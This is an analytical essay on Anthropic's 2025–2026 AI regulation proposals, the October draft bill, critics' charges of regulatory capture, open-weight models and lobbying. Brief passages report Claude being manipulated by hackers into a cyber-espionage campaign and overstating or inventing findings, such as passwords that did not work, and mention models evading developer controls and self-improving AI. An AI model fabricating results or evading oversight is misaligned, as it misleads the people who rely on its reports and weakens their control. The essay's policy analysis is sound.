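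Each company would regularly engage at least one qualified outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the company's most capable models, and be able to question the company about its safeguards. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions. To discourage companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random.

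Under the main option for blocking unsafe models, a government agency could act if it found any of four violations:

1. The company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The company's assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

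The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from deploying further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggested that legislators could limit the agency by making it go to court for these remedies and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. If a catastrophe was imminent, the agency might be able to act first, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it.

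The first three violations are useful because officials can check them without measuring the danger themselves. The fourth depends on what someone considers a "significant" risk, and the framework gives no numerical threshold. If legislators adopted the limit on the agency's own judgment, government testers could find a serious danger and still have no power to act when the company and its evaluator disagreed. The framework also calls for regular outside reviews but does not require one before every release. Aviation regulators approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, so Amodei's comparison suggests a stricter rule than his company proposed.

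The framework also does not fully fit Anthropic's 2024 premise that companies bear little burden until a model is dangerous. The reports, outside reviews and security tests apply to every company above the computing and spending thresholds, whatever its tests find. Only the strongest remedies depend on measured risk, and even those only partly. Companies that spend a billion dollars a year on research can probably afford these duties, but Anthropic's 2024 argument was not about what companies could afford.

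### The October draft

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

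Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could suspend a model. No other agency or official could suspend one. Evaluators would register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The companies they assessed could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

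Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluation and override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but leave child-safety laws in place. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's much weaker. It contained no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

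The court procedure drew more objections. Judges would not defer to Commerce or to the evaluators, and they would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law. Hashim acknowledged that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated research.

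An Anthropic spokesperson said the October draft bill represented the proposals in the June framework. The court procedure was one of the framework's options, but the framework treated an imminent catastrophe as a reason to let the agency act faster, while the draft let the government block a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. The framework also opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and the draft fell well short of that.

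The Commerce Department's order in June gave Anthropic good reason to want protection from officials. A court could have demanded the evidence for that order. But judges can check whether an order is arbitrary without requiring proof that a disaster is imminent, so this concern supports the court's role more than it supports the draft's high threshold.

The draft also gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, an odd omission for a company that had called for adaptable regulation since 2024. With the state laws gone, only Congress could have strengthened the rules, and Amodei had complained that Congress could take several years to act.

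After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language and that his team had exceeded its task by writing a complete document, which he had not read. He called the preemption wording too broad but said that Anthropic's position had not changed. His account is hard to reconcile with the company's October statement, in which the spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies".

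### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The company adds filters and prepares to release the model. An outside evaluator thinks a determined group could eventually get past the filters, but nobody knows of any group that is trying.

Under SB 53, the company must publish a summary of the risk and follow its own safety framework. If it has promised to withhold such a model until the filters meet a certain standard, it could be penalized for releasing the model before then. If it has promised only to add filters, it can release the model.

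Under the June framework, the agency could seek a fine or restrictions if the evaluator found that a significant risk of catastrophe remained. If the evaluator thought the filters had made the risk small enough, the agency might have no grounds to act, even if its own experts disagreed.

Under the October draft, Commerce would need to convince a court that mass injury or enormous damage was imminent, not just possible. With no known plot and a model that had not yet been released, Commerce would probably fail, and the company could go ahead with the release.

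Anthropic's argument was originally about models like this, which have a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used. Under the draft, the government could not have blocked a company that declined to take the precautions Anthropic took with Claude Opus 4 unless it also proved an imminent danger.

### The November letter

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in an accelerating cycle.

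The letter departed from the October draft on preemption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approvingly quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wrote that companies should remain liable for harm even if they complied with the law, but that liability alone could not ensure safety. In July 2024, Anthropic had relied on liability for most of what it now wanted regulation to achieve.

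The proposed speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company's waiting period could grow over time. A rule like this slows a company down with every new frontier model, including those that turn out to be harmless. The case for it therefore depends on the stronger claim that AI is improving too quickly for testing and safeguards to keep up, rather than on the premise that duties burden companies little until tests find danger.

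Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the letter a step in the right direction but far too weak. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate one.

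Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The politics may soon change, because Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei said in December that he would join the company's lobbying in Washington and the states.

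## The charges of regulatory capture and fear-mongering

Some critics think Anthropic's proposals are too weak, but others think the company wants strict rules for selfish reasons. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

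Sacks made two claims. The first is that Anthropic is engaged in regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public. Here, that would mean rules that burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. The second is that the company exaggerates the danger to get those rules. Either claim could be true without the other, because a real danger might lead to rules that happen to favour large companies, and an exaggerated one might lead to rules that hurt Anthropic most.

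### Jack Clark's essay

Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had just published a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature". He was "deeply afraid", partly because Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as though it was aware of being a tool, and partly because AI had begun to write some of the code for its successors.

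Clark's policy requests were much milder than his imagery. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data about jobs, monitor their products' effects on mental health and publish details about misaligned systems. He expected some crisis to come anyway, and he wanted transparency rules in place before it did. He remarked that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit a panic.

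Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. California had enacted SB 53, its transparency law, about two weeks earlier. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

A week later Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, gave a fuller answer. SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times the limit. Amodei added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". This answers the charge about startups fairly well,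 but it doesn't address companies with revenue just above $500 million.

### The cyberattack report

The next dispute began that November, when Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. The hackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. It also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

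When Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut posted his alarm on X, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun said these people were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence", as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*.

Security experts were divided. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were ordinary and that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others recognise the attack. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said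 that humans had done the hardest part, which was building the system around Claude. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude, and said that Anthropic had shared the technical traces privately.

The criticism of the evidence was therefore partly right, but it doesn't establish LeCun's theory about the motive. The hackers had misused Anthropic's own closed model, which does little to promote closed models. In its report, Anthropic called for better defences and more sharing of information about threats, and didn't mention restricting open models. The episode did show one advantage of a closed model, because Anthropic could see the hackers' activity and ban their accounts, which no developer can do once people run a downloaded copy on their own machines.

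### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one called Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower cost. Reports followed that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 77 organisations published a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed it, and Google and OpenAI added their names that weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout.

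Sacks suggested that Anthropic was using safety to protect its closed-model business. On the day the letter appeared, Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, made a similar case in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person startup could not manage complex compliance rules. He also argued that suppressing open models would push businesses to buy access from companies such as Anthropic. He compared this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

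Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect US companies from competition but do little about terrorists or hostile governments. He preferred tighter controls on chips, action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs without permission, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

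Miller's ten-person startup would fall far below the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework. But it might build its product on an open model from a developer the framework covers. If the government blocked that model, the startup would have to find another supplier.

The same tests can also produce different results for different companies. Suppose two companies build models that are equally able to help with a biological weapon. One sells access through its own servers, where filters block dangerous requests. The other publishes its weights, so users can remove the safeguards. The June framework takes safeguards into account, so the first might pass and the second fail. That would help Anthropic commercially, but it would also reflect a real difference in risk, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that others have already copied.

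Amodei thinks tests should be used to determine how large that difference is. He disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives biology as a likely exception, since making a dangerous virus could be much quicker than producing and distributing a vaccine. The tests would need to measure a model's knowledge, how easily users can remove its safeguards, and how much harm they could then do.

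### A "DMV for AI"

The argument resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn reported that an Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the claim himself. Baker had no recording or named witness, so the story is weak evidence.

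Baker also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Amodei answered that the cause was a much older distrust of companies and governments, and that only real benefits, such as cured diseases, would overcome it. Ma (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei had recently softened his warnings about job losses as Anthropic approached its stock market listing.

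Sacks's more serious objection was that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would have to wait for tests and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits.

The June framework mostly avoids the testing queue because it does not require an outside review before every release. But in July and August Amodei supported compulsory testing before release, which could delay models if there were too few qualified testers. A large company could live on sales of its existing models during a delay, but a smaller one with a single new product might run out of money. A firm deadline for the testers would reduce this problem, though it might force them to stop before they had an answer.

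Amodei had already conceded part of the point about China. He wrote in July that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too. Kahn answered Sacks by noting that some Chinese AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. Those rules show that China is willing to regulate AI, but labelling requirements don't delay a frontier model the way safety tests might.

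### Who would bear the costs

Amodei claimed in his August reply that Anthropic tries to slow the leading companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. The exemptions support his claim about small companies. To illustrate how a fixed cost affects companies that are not exempt, suppose that compliance costs each of them $10 million a year, an invented figure.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
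|---|---|---|
| $490 million | None (exempt) | 0% |
| $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
| $5 billion | $10 million | 0.2% |
| $65 billion | $10 million | 0.015% |

The company in the last row is about the size of Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. The company at the threshold pays a share of its revenue for compliance that is 130 times as large. Its costs also jump when it crosses the threshold. If its revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million, compliance takes half of the extra $20 million. The rules can therefore protect small firms and still favour the largest firms over mid-sized ones.

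Anthropic's head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED pointed out that a few well-funded startups arguably could, since competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars. The June framework's threshold for research spending could also cover companies with almost no revenue.

A $10 million compliance cost would still be a minor obstacle compared with the price of computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing in a single quarter, 500 times that amount. But a $100 million compliance cost would take a fifth of the revenue of a company at the threshold. Judging the competitive effect properly requires estimates of what the tests, reports and security measures would cost.

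Some duties would fall more heavily on the leading companies. Amodei wants more rigorous tests for the most capable models and a limit on the pace of the very best ones, which would let other companies catch up. Fines under the June framework would rise with global revenue. But a company that catches up would face the same tests and limits, and by then the leader would have had time to sell its product and learn how to comply.

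Who designs the tests may matter more than who is exempt. Under the June framework, companies would still run their own tests, as Anthropic has done since 2023. If regulators adopted Anthropic's methods as the standard, the company would have to change little, while a rival with equally good but different methods would have to replace them. An agency could reduce this advantage by specifying what a test must show and accepting any method that shows it.

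The framework suggests paying evaluators from government money or a common industry fund, so that they don't depend on the company they assess. It does not specify how companies would share the cost of such a fund. Suppose one company has $500 million in revenue and another has $65 billion, and each needs a $10 million evaluation. If they split the $20 million bill in proportion to revenue, the smaller would pay about $153,000 and the larger about $19.8 million, or 0.03% of revenue each. This would remove most of the larger company's advantage in evaluation costs.

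The behaviour of Anthropic's largest competitors is also evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge. If SB 53 mainly protected large AI companies, the others should have welcomed it, but Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could accept it. A narrower version of the charge could still be right, because Anthropic's existing practices may have left it with the smallest extra compliance costs.

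### Lobbying and political spending

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, and its lobbyists worked on chip exports and cybersecurity as well as safety standards. Meta spent far more than either company, with $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

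Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a super PAC that supports AI regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reported that some members of Congress suspected the company of trying to shut out competitors. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a pro-regulation super PAC, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

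Public First Action gave $3 million to a group backing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for Congress. He lost to a fellow Democrat who benefited from attacks on Bores by Leading the Future, a rival super PAC with links to OpenAI, so AI money was spent on both sides. The spending shows that Anthropic cares a great deal about the rules, but not whether it wants to prevent a catastrophe or handicap its rivals.

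### Sincerity and evidence

Many of Anthropic's other acts are just as ambiguous. Both a sincere company and a cynical one would warn often about the danger, for example. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count in which five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times the rate for OpenAI and its chief executive. The count does not show whether they exaggerate. Careful conduct can also be profitable, because a reputation for safety attracts business customers, as Fortune (2026) noted.

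Acts that hurt the company or weaken its case are more informative. Anthropic published the early biology trials in which its models gave no significant help, and it helped sponsor the research that led to the larger laboratory trial. A company that only wanted to frighten legislators would have had good reason to do neither. Anthropic also stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, which Amodei said meant giving up significant revenue, but the decision also fitted its campaign for chip controls. Its warnings may also have backfired, since critics said they helped provoke the June order that cut off foreign users.

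Other actions suggest self-interest. The October draft bill would have made it very hard for the government to block a model, which is difficult to reconcile with the danger Amodei describes. Lansing (2026) observed in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company had opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. But if Anthropic had planned to use regulation to hamper rivals, the stricter bill would have worked better. Its record is more consistent with wanting credit for supporting regulation without accepting much control over itself.

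People can also be both sincere and biased. Employees who believe their company makes AI safer have a reason to think whatever helps the company helps the public. Amodei has acknowledged "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, wrote in his February 2026 resignation letter that staff constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

A company's motive affects how strong its warning is as evidence. For example, a listener might start out thinking a danger is 50% likely to be real. A company with something to gain might issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Its warning should then raise the listener's estimate to 60%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. A warning from an independent tester who would also warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, but only 10% of the time if it weren't,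 should raise the estimate to 90%. The company's motive makes its warning much less informative, but it gives the listener no reason to think the danger less likely than before the warning.

The remedy is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. There was almost none in 2023, and outsiders could check little in the 2025 cyberattack report. The British government's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are much harder to dismiss as fear-mongering, because the testers were not selling the model. The critics have commercial ties too. LeCun worked for a company that released open-weight models, Sacks and Baker are investors, and Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models. These ties don't make them wrong about open models, but their claim that broad access favours defenders needs testing as much as Amodei's doubts do.
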